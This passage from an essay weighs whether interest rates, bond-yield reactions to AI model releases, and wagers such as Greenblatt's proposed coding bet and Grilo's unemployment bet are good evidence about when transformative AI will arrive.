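The main objection is that AGI could lower interest rates instead of raising them. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains can go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend in future, so they save more, which pushes the safe rate down. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under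 Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting transformative AI would raise interest rates substantially. In that model, households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. The effect on interest rates therefore depends on who ends up with the gains, which nobody knows.

Nicholas Decker raises another objection in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If AI leads to much better goods at the same prices, a dollar may bring more enjoyment in the future than it does now. People would then have a reason to save more, and interest rates would fall.

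*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) looks at US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term yields tended to fall around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus' median date for AGI moved earlier. On the simplest theory, yields should have risen when AI looked closer.

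In a simple model, these falls mean that after a release, investors expected slightly slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. But there are other explanations. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, suggests that good AI news makes US government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more.

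The pattern holds in most of Andrews and Farboodi's checks, but it comes from few events, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price, which ought to be sensitive to AI news, showed no clear reaction. The study suggests that investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show when they expect it to transform the economy. Until economists agree on whether that expectation raises or lowers interest rates, today's rates are only weak evidence for long timelines.

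### Why some bettors go back to coding

In 2025 Greenblatt offered Grilo a prepaid bet on programming. Grilo would pay him $50,000 immediately, and Greenblatt would repay $75,000 if, by 2031, AI couldn't automate the job of a typical senior software engineer as it was in 2025. Greenblatt wanted a milestone that would be settled while people could still intervene. Money would probably still be useful then, and the loser would be around to pay.

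Grilo declined. The stake was a large fraction of his savings, and he also expected AI to have largely automated software engineering by 2031. But he doubted that this would cause explosive growth. A coding bet would have resolved in time, but it couldn't have settled their main disagreement about what would happen to the economy afterwards.

Grilo has since bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. Unemployment is closer to the economic effects they disagree about, and the bet resolves soon enough for the money to matter. But if Grilo wins, someone with short timelines can attribute the result to the diffusion gap.
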